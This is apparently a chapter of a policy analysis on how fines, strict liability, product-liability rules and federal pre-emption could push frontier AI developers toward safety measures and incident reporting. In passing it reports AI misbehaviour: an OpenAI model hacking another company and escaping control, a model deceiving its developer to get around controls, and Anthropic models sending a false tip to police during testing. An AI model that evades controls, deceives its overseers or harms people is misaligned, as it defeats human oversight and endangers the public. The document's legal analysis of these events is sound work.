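Shields and indemnities reward developers for taking precautions. A legislature can also make it more expensive to skip them, either by fining developers that break a safety rule or by making it easier for injured people to win in court.

### Four laws that fine developers

Someone drafting a fine has to decide what triggers it, how large it can be, how officials will learn of violations and who may enforce it. California, New York and Illinois have made similar choices, and the EU has made rather different ones.

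| Law | Who can be fined | What the developer must do | Maximum fine | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10^26 operations | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report on each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |
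| New York RAISE Act | The same | Much the same, but report within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Law, takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same | Much the same as New York, plus a yearly outside audit | As in New York, plus $1,000 a day for missing or uncorrected disclosure statements | Law, mostly takes effect on 1 January 2027, with the framework and audit duties following in 2028 |
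| EU AI Act | Anyone who puts a general-purpose model on the EU market | Document the model; above 10^25 operations, also assess and reduce systemic risks and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026; models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 |

The statute reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) fines a large developer for failing to publish or send a required document, making a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, failing to report an incident or breaking its own framework. It doesn't fine a developer for an accident itself. If a model caused 60 deaths, its developer would owe no fine under SB 53 as long as it had published its documents, told the truth, followed its framework and reported the deaths on time. The Act doesn't cap liability, because it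 leaves victims' rights under other laws untouched. Schwarcz and Wolff make it sound like a cap when they describe the $1 million as a limit on penalties for incidents that kill more than 50 people.

The Act also has a gap, because its penalty section covers only large developers. A developer that trains a model above the computing threshold but earns less than $500 million a year must still report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements, but it faces no fine under the Act for ignoring those duties. New York's current penalty section, *Section 1427* (New York State Senate, 2026), has the same limit.

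If developers are fined for breaking their own frameworks, they can avoid the fines by promising less. If California raised the maximum fine to $100 million, some developers would follow their frameworks more carefully and others would rewrite them in vaguer language. SB 53 discourages such rewriting a little by requiring a developer to publish any material change within 30 days and justify it. The EU avoids much of the problem by requiring developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks whatever their own plans promise. Its regulators then have to judge whether a developer has done enough, which is much harder than checking whether it kept a promise.

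### How officials find out

A missing document is easy to spot, and an outsider may do so at no cost to the state. In September 2026, for example, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, said that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including one for loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases*, reported the group's view that this may have broken SB 53, though this is an allegation rather than a finding.

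Incidents inside a company are harder to discover. SB 53 protects employees who work on critical safety risks if they report a violation to the attorney general, and it requires large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois's audits will give outsiders another chance to find incidents, but otherwise the state depends on developers to report their own.

Suppose reporting an incident would cost a developer $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers. If it hides the incident and someone finds out, it loses the $30 million anyway and also pays a fine. With a $1 million fine, a developer that cares only about money reports the incident only if it thinks the chance of discovery is above about 97%. If the chance is 50%, the fine would have to exceed $30 million. Concealment is therefore a problem for both fines and liability, because a rule that increases what victims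 can win also increases what a developer saves by hiding an incident. Some proposals reduce the liability of firms that report.

The definition of an incident matters as much as the fine. In California, a critical safety incident generally involves death, injury or a catastrophe. The main exception is when a model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke deception, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. OpenAI's model hacked another company in July 2026 without any reported injuries, so OpenAI could argue that it did not have to report the hack.

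The California Attorney General's Office pursued OpenAI anyway. In September it announced a subpoena to the company as part of an investigation of what it calls the Hugging Face incident (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). Attorney General Rob Bonta sued in mid-November, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026).

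Only the attorney general can collect the fines in any of the three states, and New York and Illinois expressly deny private citizens a right to sue over violations. This prevents large numbers of lawsuits about paperwork, but an attorney general with few technical staff, or with friends in the industry, may bring no cases. In the EU, the European Commission imposes the fines and must show that the developer broke the rules intentionally or negligently.

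In October 2026 the White House's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose and fix incidents or face consequences. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) describes those consequences as unspecified. A company can't weigh a penalty of unknown size for breaking an unnamed rule, though it may comply to stay on good terms with the White House.

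### When $1 million is enough

For a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue, the state maximums of $1 million for a first violation are 0.005% of revenue, and the EU maximum of 3% is $600 million. In the earlier example, where officials detected half of all violations, a fine had to exceed $40 million to make measure A worth its cost. The EU maximum is 15 times that amount, and the state maximums are one-fortieth of it.

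A small fine can be enough to enforce a duty that costs little to meet. If a report on a new model costs $200,000 to prepare, a developer with a 50% chance of being caught and fined $1 million would expect to lose more by not publishing it. The state laws mostly require documents, so their fines fit their duties better than a comparison with developers' revenue suggests. The fines can be too small when a developer's framework promises something expensive, such as delaying a release until testers have finished, because the developer can break the promise and pay $1 million.

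Fines can add up over repeated violations, but slowly. Eight violations in New York would cost a developer at most $22 million, just more than measure A, and it would take 21 violations in California to reach the cost of measure A. SB 53 doesn't specify whether a report that stays unpublished for 50 days is one violation or 50. A drafter can settle this in a sentence, for example by making each day a separate violation. Illinois charges by the day for missing disclosure statements, but at $1,000 a day, a full year's delay adds only $365,000.

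Publicity about a violation can hurt a developer more than the fine. A business customer may drop a supplier that a court has found dishonest about safety, and an injured person's lawyers can use the finding as evidence. This pressure is weaker for incidents than for documents that are visibly missing, because SB 53 exempts incident reports from California's public records law and the state publishes only anonymised totals, the first due from January 2027.

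An injunction, a court order to do something or stop doing it, is even more powerful. The $20 billion developer earns about $55 million a day, so a one-day ban on selling its model would cost it more than 50 times the maximum fine for a first violation. The EU can restrict a model or order its withdrawal. An earlier version of the RAISE Act, preserved in Counsel Stack's *N.Y. General Business § 1422* (2026), let the attorney general seek injunctions, but the current penalty section, like SB 53's, mentions only monetary penalties.

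State officials can sometimes get an injunction under older laws. Bonta's suit accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance, according to Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026), and the usual remedy for a public nuisance is an order to end it. That route is slower and less certain than using an injunction clause in the safety law itself. The Great American AI Act, a federal discussion draft, would include both fines and injunctions, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026).

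### The larger penalties that California and New York gave up

California nearly adopted a much bigger fine in 2024. SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, would have applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train. Before training such a model, a developer would have needed a way to shut it down completely. The bill also required a written safety protocol and reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar disasters.

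If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could seek a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For a model trained with $1 billion of computing, the maximum would be $100 million for the first violation and $300 million for each later one. Tying the fine to training cost raises the maximum for more expensive models, and the court doesn't have to estimate the danger in dollars.

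If someone fine-tuned a published model for less than $10 million, the original developer remained responsible for the result. Open-weight developers objected that they could therefore face penalties for changes they had not made and could not reverse. Supporters replied that developers should consider the risk of cheap misuse before publishing weights that nobody can recall.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it regulated models by size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in high-risk settings. A year later he signed SB 53, which also selects models by the amount of computing used, so that objection can't fully explain the change. SB 53 differs more clearly in having no general duty of care and much smaller penalties. According to Schwarcz and Wolff, its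 sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, told NBC News that SB 1047 had been more about liability and SB 53 was more about transparency. Winshell (2025) reported in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* that the legislature weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry.

New York also lowered its fines. The RAISE Act originally allowed fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, an amendment cut both amounts by 90%. Consistent state laws make compliance simpler, but states could also have achieved that consistency by adopting the higher fines.

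### Strict liability for catastrophes

Liability, unlike fines, leaves enforcement to the people who are hurt, and it has some unexpected supporters. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the former White House AI adviser David Sacks both argue that existing liability law would work better than new safety rules. But existing law may not be enough. The law professor Ryan Calo told Axios (*Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, 2026) that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI developers without new legislation.

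The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill for legislators to copy. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (July 2026) summarises the bill, which has no legal force of its own. The developer of an AI model trained with more than 10^26 operations would be strictly liable if the model caused a catastrophe. The bill defines a catastrophe as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or significant disruption of critical infrastructure. Victims could sue individually or as a class, and the attorney general could seek penalties. Deployers, universities and users would be exempt, and a developer couldn't use a contract to make them pay its share.

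Illinois's SB 3444 would have done nearly the opposite, removing a developer's liability at roughly the point where this bill makes it strict. The neighbour gains nothing from this bill, since one injury isn't a catastrophe. But the bill counts harm over any 12-month period as well as in single events, so 100 separate deaths linked to one chatbot in a year might qualify. In that case, the first family to sue wouldn't know whether strict liability applied to its case until later deaths brought the total to 100.

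The institute argues that victims can't prove carelessness when the developer holds all the evidence. Strict liability removes the need to prove it, which in the earlier model raises q, the chance that a court holds the developer liable. In that model, a developer that could pay $10 billion but expected to lose only three cases in ten bought neither safety measure. If strict liability doubled its chance of losing to six in ten, the most it could expect to pay would rise from $3 billion to $6 billion, and it would buy both.

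Raising liability doesn't remove the burden of proving that the model caused the harm. Schwarcz and Wolff point out that if an attacker uses an AI tool to find a software flaw and write the malware, the victim may never learn that AI was involved. The same difficulty would arise with a biological weapon if its maker deleted his conversations with the model. Fines have an advantage here because the state has to prove only that the developer broke a rule.

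Strict liability also doesn't help much with a developer that can't pay the damages. A company worth $1 billion already loses everything if it loses the case. In the running example, making it more likely to lose therefore adds at most $10 million a year to its expected costs, half of what measure A costs.

The usual objection to strict liability is that it deters too much, and this objection is strongest for open-weight models. Under the model bill, a developer that publishes weights is liable for five years for any reasonably foreseeable catastrophe, including one caused by someone else's modified version. Suppose there is a 1% chance of a $2 billion accident in those five years. The developer then has an expected liability of $20 million for a model it gives away, so it will publish only if it gains that much in some other way, even if the public would gain far more. But if the developer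 doesn't bear the $20 million risk, someone else has to. Most small developers are exempt because they train models well below the bill's computing threshold.

### Bills on AI agents

Two federal proposals from October 2026 deal with AI agents. Representative Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act), according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. It is not yet a bill before Congress. The draft would make developers pay for harm their agents cause, even if the developers took reasonable care. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that it would also make it easier for third parties to sue.

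Gabriel Weil, the law professor who called the Illinois shield "pretty indefensible", thinks the current gap in liability is serious. *Trump’s AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that he told Bloomberg agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, and added, "And yet no one could be liable under current law". Ramakrishnan identified much the same gap but would fill it with a duty to take care. Trahan's draft goes further and comes close to treating a developer as an employer who is liable for what its staff do, an approach Ramakrishnan rejects.

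A narrower bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they fail to put reasonable limits on their models' hacking abilities. Liability would be criminal as well as civil, and would cover those who operate agents as well as those who develop them, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). The main federal hacking law requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts without instructions. A test of reasonable limits avoids that problem and gives careful developers a defence, which should reduce over-deterrence. Juries would still have to decide which limits are reasonable for a model that also helps people repair software.

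### Treating a model as a product

Legislatures can also raise liability by settling whether an AI model is a product, the question Judge Schulman faces in San Francisco. The Future of Life Institute's second model bill, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, defines a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. The neighbour could then bring her design-defect claim without first arguing about whether ChatGPT is a service, but she would still have to prove a defect. The bill lists what a court should consider, including whether a person could realistically have stopped the model in time, whether testers had enough independence and access, and whether the safeguards held up against foreseeable jailbreaks.

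A developer would have to keep its test results, logs and incident reports for six years. If it couldn't produce them, the court could assume that they would have hurt its case. This works better against concealment than a small fine, because a developer without its records could lose the whole lawsuit. But the assumption applies only to whether the model was defective. A drafter who wants to help plaintiffs prove causation should extend it to missing records of what the model told the attacker.

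Following government rules or industry standards would not by itself defeat a claim, so the bill is incompatible with a safe harbour. It also covers many more companies than its title suggests. A company counts as a frontier developer if it exceeds 10^26 operations or if it develops or controls a frontier model, and the definition of a frontier model has no computing threshold. That definition covers any model that has abilities in two areas, such as language and reasoning, and could cause death or severe psychological harm if nobody controlled it. A start-up with a modest companion chatbot could easily qualify. If the institute wants to cover only the largest companies, as in its other bill, it should use the same computing threshold in both definitions.

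Open-weight developers could avoid liability by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model and that the alteration caused the harm. But ordinary fine-tuning doesn't count as a substantial alteration, and neither does any change that the developer should have known its release would make possible. Because stripping out safeguards is a well-known practice, the exception would rarely protect these developers.

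The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would create a similar federal claim. The bill will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act* explains that individuals, classes of victims and state or federal attorneys general could sue a developer over a defective design, a failure to warn, a broken express warranty or an unreasonably dangerous product. The claimant would normally have to show that a reasonable alternative design was available. Leake Andersson's *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers* adds that a claimant could instead show that the design was manifestly unreasonable, and that a court could sometimes infer a defect without proof of a specific one.

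Unusually, the bill makes deployers, the companies that put a system to use, liable as though they were the developer if the developer is bankrupt or beyond the reach of American courts. A hospital would then have good reason to buy from a developer that can pay damages, which partly addresses the judgment-proof problem. This would put small developers at a disadvantage, because customers would worry about inheriting their liability, and the bill has no size threshold to protect small firms.

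The AI LEAD Act would apply to any lawsuit filed after it passes, even over harm that happened earlier, so its start date needs the same correction as the RISE Act's. It would override only conflicting state law and would let states offer stronger protection, so it wouldn't give developers the single national rule that many of them want.

### Europe's presumption of defect

The EU's new Product Liability Directive links safety rules to private claims. It covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Software, including AI systems, counts as a product, but free and open-source software supplied outside commercial activity is exempt. Liability is strict, but the claimant has to prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them.

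A court must presume that a product is defective if the claimant shows that it broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage she suffered. It must also presume a defect if the defendant refuses to disclose relevant evidence when ordered to, or if an obvious malfunction during ordinary use caused the damage. This last rule resembles the malfunction doctrine that Ramakrishnan proposes for American courts. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant may need to show only that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

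In the running example, the developer that could pay $10 billion expects to lose three cases in ten. If the law requires measure A and the developer skips it, the presumption doubles the chance of losing to six in ten. Skipping both measures then costs an expected $60 million a year. Adding A lowers the total to $35 million, made up of $20 million for the measure and $15 million in expected damages. Adding B as well would raise the total to $37 million, so the developer adopts only A. A shield conditional on A would produce the same precautions, but under the presumption, victims can still sue a developer that complied.

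How far this applies to language models depends on which requirements count. The AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, such as some medical AI, clearly concern product safety. It is less clear whether its duties for general-purpose models count, because they address systemic risk, meaning large-scale harm. If the neighbour lived in Munich, the developer would argue that those duties were never meant to prevent a single assault. The AI LEAD Act has a comparable rule that treats violations of safety laws as defects, according to PolicyRisk. State legislatures could similarly specify which violations of their AI laws create a presumption, and for which injuries.

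### Charging developers for near misses

None of these bills solves the problem of an accident too large for anyone to pay for. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes collecting the money earlier, through lawsuits over smaller accidents that come from the same weaknesses that could cause a catastrophe. When such a lawsuit succeeds, Weil would have the court add punitive damages to reflect the much larger harm the developer risked and could never have paid for.

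For example, the developer worth $1 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $10 billion disaster and could leave $9 billion of the damage unpaid. Suppose the fault that would cause the disaster also causes small accidents, costing $5 million each, 20 times as often. For each small accident, the court charges the company one twentieth of the unpaid $9 billion, or $450 million, which the company can pay.

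With neither safety measure, the developer expects one small accident every five years and damages of about $101 million a year, almost exactly what it would owe if it could pay for the disaster. If each measure reduces both kinds of accident in the same proportion, measure A lowers the developer's total cost to $70.5 million, and both measures together lower it to $65.4 million. The capped developer, which ignored safety in the earlier table, therefore buys both measures, as a developer with unlimited money would.

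American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, so Weil's plan would require a change in the law. He would also make developers strictly liable for such harms and require them to carry insurance. Insurance matters because a start-up with $50 million could not pay a $450 million award, but insurers are reluctant to sell large policies, which limits how much the requirement can help.

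The award depends heavily on the assumption that small accidents are 20 times as common as disasters. If they were 2,000 times as common, the right award would be $4.5 million, and nobody has the data to tell which ratio is closer. An award set too high would discourage useful models. A developer might also learn to prevent the small accidents without reducing the large risk, by blocking one embarrassing behaviour and leaving the underlying fault in place. Weil would therefore impose the largest awards for accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely. That is the right principle, but a jury would have to understand why a model failed, which its developers may not know themselves.

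Punitive awards this large may also be unconstitutional. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. A punitive award of $450 million on top of $5 million in compensation is 90 times as large. Weil's argument would have to rely on the court's earlier view that judges may consider harm that might have happened. A clear statute would help, though it couldn't override the Constitution.

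Some near misses would not lead to punitive damages. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its models had sent a false tip to the police during testing. An incident like that can reveal a serious fault without injuring anyone enough to bring a lawsuit, and without a lawsuit no court can award punitive damages. A legislature could instead require the developer to pay the state a penalty, set by the same calculation, which would not require an injured plaintiff. The penalty would be subject to constitutional limits on excessive fines, and the attorney general would have to estimate the risk in place of the jury.

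Either version gives developers a much stronger incentive to hide accidents. A developer that expects to pay $455 million after an accident, and thinks it has an even chance of hiding the accident, will report it only if the extra penalty for concealment exceeds $455 million. SB 53's maximum penalty for failing to report an incident is $1 million.

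## Combining protection and penalties in one law

A liability shield has little appeal for a developer with little to lose in court, and the fines in current state laws are too small to make an expensive precaution worthwhile. Combining them can make up for both weaknesses, but a badly matched shield and penalty can leave people less safe than ordinary liability would.

Under the simplest combination, a developer that adopts the listed measures gets a shield, and one that opts out faces ordinary liability. Ball's framework and Ohio's HB 628 both work this way. A stricter law makes the measures compulsory, fines developers that lack them and shields those that comply. The Energy Department similarly combines indemnity and fines for its nuclear contractors. A law can also give partial protection that grows with each measure a developer adopts. HB 628 does this to a small extent, because a developer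 that has a certifier verify more risks gains protection against more claims.

### Two developers under seven rules

In the running example, measure A costs $20 million a year and halves a 1% yearly chance of a $10 billion accident. Measure B costs another $5 million and lowers the chance to 0.4%. The table compares a developer that can lose at most $1 billion with one that could pay the full $10 billion. Liability is again strict, courts never miss a case, and officials catch half of all violations.

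| Rule | Developer with $1 billion buys | Developer with $10 billion buys |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability | Neither | A and B |
| Voluntary shield for A | Neither | A only |
| $25 million fine for lacking A, ordinary liability | Neither | A and B |
| $25 million fine for lacking A, shield for having it | A only | A only |
| $35 million fine for lacking A, ordinary liability | A only | A and B |
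| Liability capped at $5 billion with A, $3 billion with A and B | Neither | A and B |
| The same caps, plus a $35 million fine for lacking A | A only | A and B |

If the smaller developer adopts A and takes the shield, it avoids the $10 million a year it would otherwise expect to pay in damages. A costs $20 million, so the expected fine for not adopting it must exceed the remaining $10 million. Officials miss half the violations, so the fine itself must exceed $20 million. Without the shield, A would lower the developer's expected damages by only $5 million, and the fine would have to exceed $30 million.

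The shield therefore lets the legislature set the fine $10 million lower, but if the accident happens despite A, victims can't collect the $1 billion that the developer has. This costs them an average of $5 million a year. Better detection would be a cheaper way to lower the fine. If every developer had to hold a certificate, officials could see at once who lacked one. A fine just above $15 million would then be enough, and victims would keep their claims.

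The state fines of $1 million for a first violation would add little. A developer needs about $2 billion at stake before it will buy A to get a voluntary shield, and the fine lowers that figure only to $1.95 billion.

A fine can still influence the smaller developer because it is due before an accident, and the developer can pay $35 million even though it could never pay the full damages. A start-up with $5 million could not pay that fine, so officials would need the power to block a release by such a company.

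Shielding the larger developer does harm because it leads the developer to drop B. A legislature could offer the shield only to companies with few assets, but a rich developer might then put its riskiest model in a thinly funded subsidiary.

In this example, a large fine on top of ordinary liability produces the most safety. Shavell's 1983 model supports using both, since a compulsory minimum constrains companies that liability can't deter, and liability gives the others a reason to do more than the minimum. As before, however, the larger developer won't release a model that earns only $40 million a year, no matter how much the public would gain from it.

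### Protection that grows with the measures taken

Graduated protection eases that problem. With A alone, the larger developer would expect to pay $45 million a year: $20 million for the measure and $25 million for a 0.5% chance of owing $5 billion. With both measures, it would expect to pay $37 million, so it would buy both and could still release a model that earns $40 million.

Requiring both A and B for a complete shield would also lead this developer to buy both. But only the cap can give it a financial reason to adopt measures that the legislature didn't list. Suppose its engineers think of a measure C, which costs $1 million a year and lowers the chance of an accident from 0.4% to 0.35%. C saves the developer nothing under a complete shield, but under the $3 billion cap it saves $1.5 million in expected liability, so the developer adopts it. Leaving some liability in place therefore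 partly answers Weil and Arnold's objection to safe harbours.

The caps have to be far enough apart. If A alone lowered the cap to $2 billion, adopting both measures would have to lower it below $1.25 billion, or the developer would adopt only A. A drafter would have to set these figures without knowing the real probabilities. Without a fine, small developers would still ignore the scheme, because a cap above their assets doesn't affect them.

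### Getting developers to report incidents

The White House has tried a threat and a reward in quick succession. In October 2026, the leaders of its Super Intelligence Force warned AI companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). One of them, the Pentagon official Emil Michael, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The group discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting.

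A month later, the task force urged federal agencies to limit regulatory liability for 12 months, and possibly longer, so that developers would report more. In *White House Urges Easing Liability to Encourage AI Disclosure*, Eastland (2026) calls this a turnaround and attributes the account to an official who was not named because the meeting was private. The official said the old standards for taking action over cyber incidents might discourage companies from sharing information.

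The two policies could work better together than either alone. In the previous section's example, reporting an incident cost a developer $30 million in lawsuits and lost customers, and the developer had an even chance of hiding the incident. Suppose federal agencies would also fine the developer $10 million for the incident itself.

| Policy | Cost of reporting | Expected cost of hiding | Developer's choice |
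|---|---|---|---|
| Threat only: $25 million penalty for hiding | $40 million | $32.5 million | Hides |
| Reward only: no agency fine for those who report | $30 million | $20 million | Hides |
| Both | $30 million | $32.5 million | Reports |
| Both, but the relief covers everyone | $30 million | $27.5 million | Hides |

The last row matters for the November policy. If agencies treat every incident more leniently for a year, a developer that hides an incident benefits as much as one that reports it, so the relief must go only to developers that report.

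The relief also has gaps. It is only a recommendation to agencies, and the Federal Trade Commission had raised the prospect of legal action over unsafe AI products just weeks earlier. It doesn't bind state attorneys general or injured people, and Bonta sued OpenAI at around the same time. The general time limit for federal civil fines is five years, so a developer that reports under a 12-month policy could face a less forgiving administration later. A statute could remove that risk by tying the protection permanently to the date of the report.

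A reporting rule also needs a workable definition of an incident. The June 2026 discussion draft of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) would count any loss of control of a frontier model, whether or not anyone was hurt. That would cover the escape of OpenAI's model in July, which California's narrower definition may not. But the draft would also count any "failure of a model's risk-mitigation measures". A single successful jailbreak might qualify, and a popular model could be jailbroken thousands of times a day. Officials would struggle to find the serious reports among the trivial ones, so drafters should add a minimum level of severity.

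### The protection for sharing cyber threats

In the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 (CISA 2015), Congress protected companies from being sued for sharing technical details of cyber threats, such as the address of a malicious server. Sharing is voluntary, but a company that shares must remove personal information it knows is irrelevant to the threat. Government bodies can't use what it shares to regulate its lawful activities. The Act also gives companies antitrust protection, so competitors can warn each other.

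This shield is much narrower than the ones in the AI bills. It protects a company from lawsuits over sharing information, but leaves it liable for the poor security that let an attacker in. A bank that lost its customers' data could tell the government how the attacker got in without being sued for sharing that information, but its customers could still sue over the loss. Companies therefore still have a reason to protect their systems, which makes the Act a good model for an AI reporting law. However, its definitions concern attacks on computer systems, so it would not protect a developer that reported how its chatbot had encouraged a man's delusions.

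The Act also shows the risk of making protection temporary. It has lapsed several times in the past two years and has continued through short extensions. A funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*. On 8 December, House lawmakers introduced another stopgap bill, not yet law, that would extend the Act again, according to Matishak (2026) in *Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve*.

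Few people seem to want the Act to disappear. The Trump administration has repeatedly asked for a renewal of several years, and business groups want a ten-year renewal attached to the annual defence bill (Starks, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*, 2026). But Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, insists that any long renewal include a provision on speech (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026). He will lose the chair in January, when Democrats take control of the Senate. Until then, a company deciding whether to share information about a threat has to consider whether the law will still be in force a week later.

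Some senators want to go much further than protecting information sharing. Alan Butler, who directs the privacy group EPIC, attacks the proposed Telecommunications Cybersecurity and Resilience Act in *Now is Not the Time to Limit Cyber Liability and State Enforcement*, published in November 2026. He objects that it would limit major technology firms' liability and states' power to take action against them. He also objects to the timing. AI systems have become very good at finding old flaws in software, and discoveries have risen alarmingly in six months, so he thinks the proposal "could make a bad problem a whole lot worse".

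The timing argument is good. When attackers can find flaws more easily, a company that delays a repair does more damage than it used to, so it should have more reason to hurry. Early warnings also become more valuable, which supports a shield like CISA 2015, an Act that Butler's article does not target. A law can reflect both points by protecting companies when they share what they know, while leaving them liable for flaws they failed to fix.

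### Pre-emption as a shield

The main federal AI proposals of 2026 pair compulsory duties with penalties and offer developers pre-emption of state law in return. Overriding a state law removes whatever liability that law created, whether or not Congress replaces it. For the neighbour, a federal act that overrode negligence law would have the same effect as complete immunity. She would still recover nothing if Congress also imposed a federal duty of care on developers that only the government could enforce.

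If a law replaces tort liability with a penalty, the developer's incentives depend on how much the penalty costs it. Suppose Congress overrode tort claims and relied on a $1 million fine for lacking measure A. The larger developer would drop both measures, and the expected harm would rise from $40 million a year to $100 million.

A legislature can block lawsuits by accident, because one word may decide whether an override of state law reaches them. A sentence preserving tort claims would settle the question. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law overriding state "requirements" for medical devices also blocked an injured patient's tort claims. In *Sprietsma v. Mercury Marine* (2002), it let a widower sue the maker of a boat engine even though a federal act overrode any state "law or regulation" on the subject, partly because another clause preserved common-law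 liability. A Senate Commerce Committee document criticised an earlier proposal to stop states from "regulating" AI, arguing that the word covers common law and product liability, so the proposal would have blocked suits over deaths caused by self-driving cars and mistaken diagnoses by medical AI.

### The June draft and the July bill

Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on 4 June 2026. The draft would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models", according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. States could still regulate how people use and deploy AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In exchange, large developers would have to accept audits and report incidents, and would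 face a penalty of $1 million per violation, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warns that this wording could override the three state laws on frontier developers. Victims would lose little directly, since those laws don't let them sue. Ordinary negligence law would probably survive because it applies to everyone, not just AI developers. A developer could still argue that a verdict against it for careless testing amounts to regulating how it develops models. The override would matter most for laws that states have yet to pass. A strict liability statute like the Future of Life Institute's would plainly target developers, and no state could enforce one for three years.

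The federal duty that would replace the state rules also has a weakness, because the more useful a model is, the more its developer can skip precautions that are worth their cost. Auditors would judge whether a developer's precautions reach "acceptable levels", which the draft defines as enough to ensure that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The model that earns $40 million a year and gives the public another $100 million of value has an expected harm of $100 million with neither A nor B. Its benefits already outweigh its risk, so it might pass without either precaution. A court applying negligence law would ask whether each precaution was worth its cost, and A prevents $50 million of harm for $20 million.

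The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) called the draft the best attempt so far at a federal framework but thought Congress should not pass it as written. LawAI wanted a narrower override of state law and somewhat stronger federal powers.

The pair's July bill, the FRONTIER Act, moved in that direction and is still in committee. It would bar states from placing new obligations on developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. According to PolicyRisk, states would keep general laws that don't target developers, rules for deployers and users, and the protection of minors, among other powers. The neighbour could still bring her negligence claim. A state might even be able to pass a strict liability law, since liability isn't one of the three areas, but developers would surely challenge it as a new obligation.

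The bill also has a much larger penalty than the June draft. The commerce secretary could order a developer to suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) puts the fine for disobeying at up to $10 million per violation per day. The developer in the previous section earns $55 million a day, so paying the fine might be cheaper than halting sales of its main model. Criminal liability for wilful violations would deter it from doing so. A developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order.

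The sponsors defend pre-emption by arguing that developers need one clear set of rules. Representative Scott Peters, who supports the bill, contrasts it with "a fifty-state patchwork" in Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*. This argument, like OpenAI's similar one in Illinois, supports uniform reports and audits better than it supports overriding tort law, because companies in other industries already sell nationwide under fifty sets of negligence rules.

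### The Senate talks

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have discussed a broader bargain, Rozen (2026) reported in *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Developers of the most capable models would owe a duty of care to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could challenge the decision in federal court. States would no longer be able to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design biological weapons.

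Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might be able to ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps. This is more flexible than a list of measures, because if the secretary knew about measures A and B, the duty could require both, and later C. The duty also puts the burden of proof on the developer before anyone is hurt, which no negligence claim can do.

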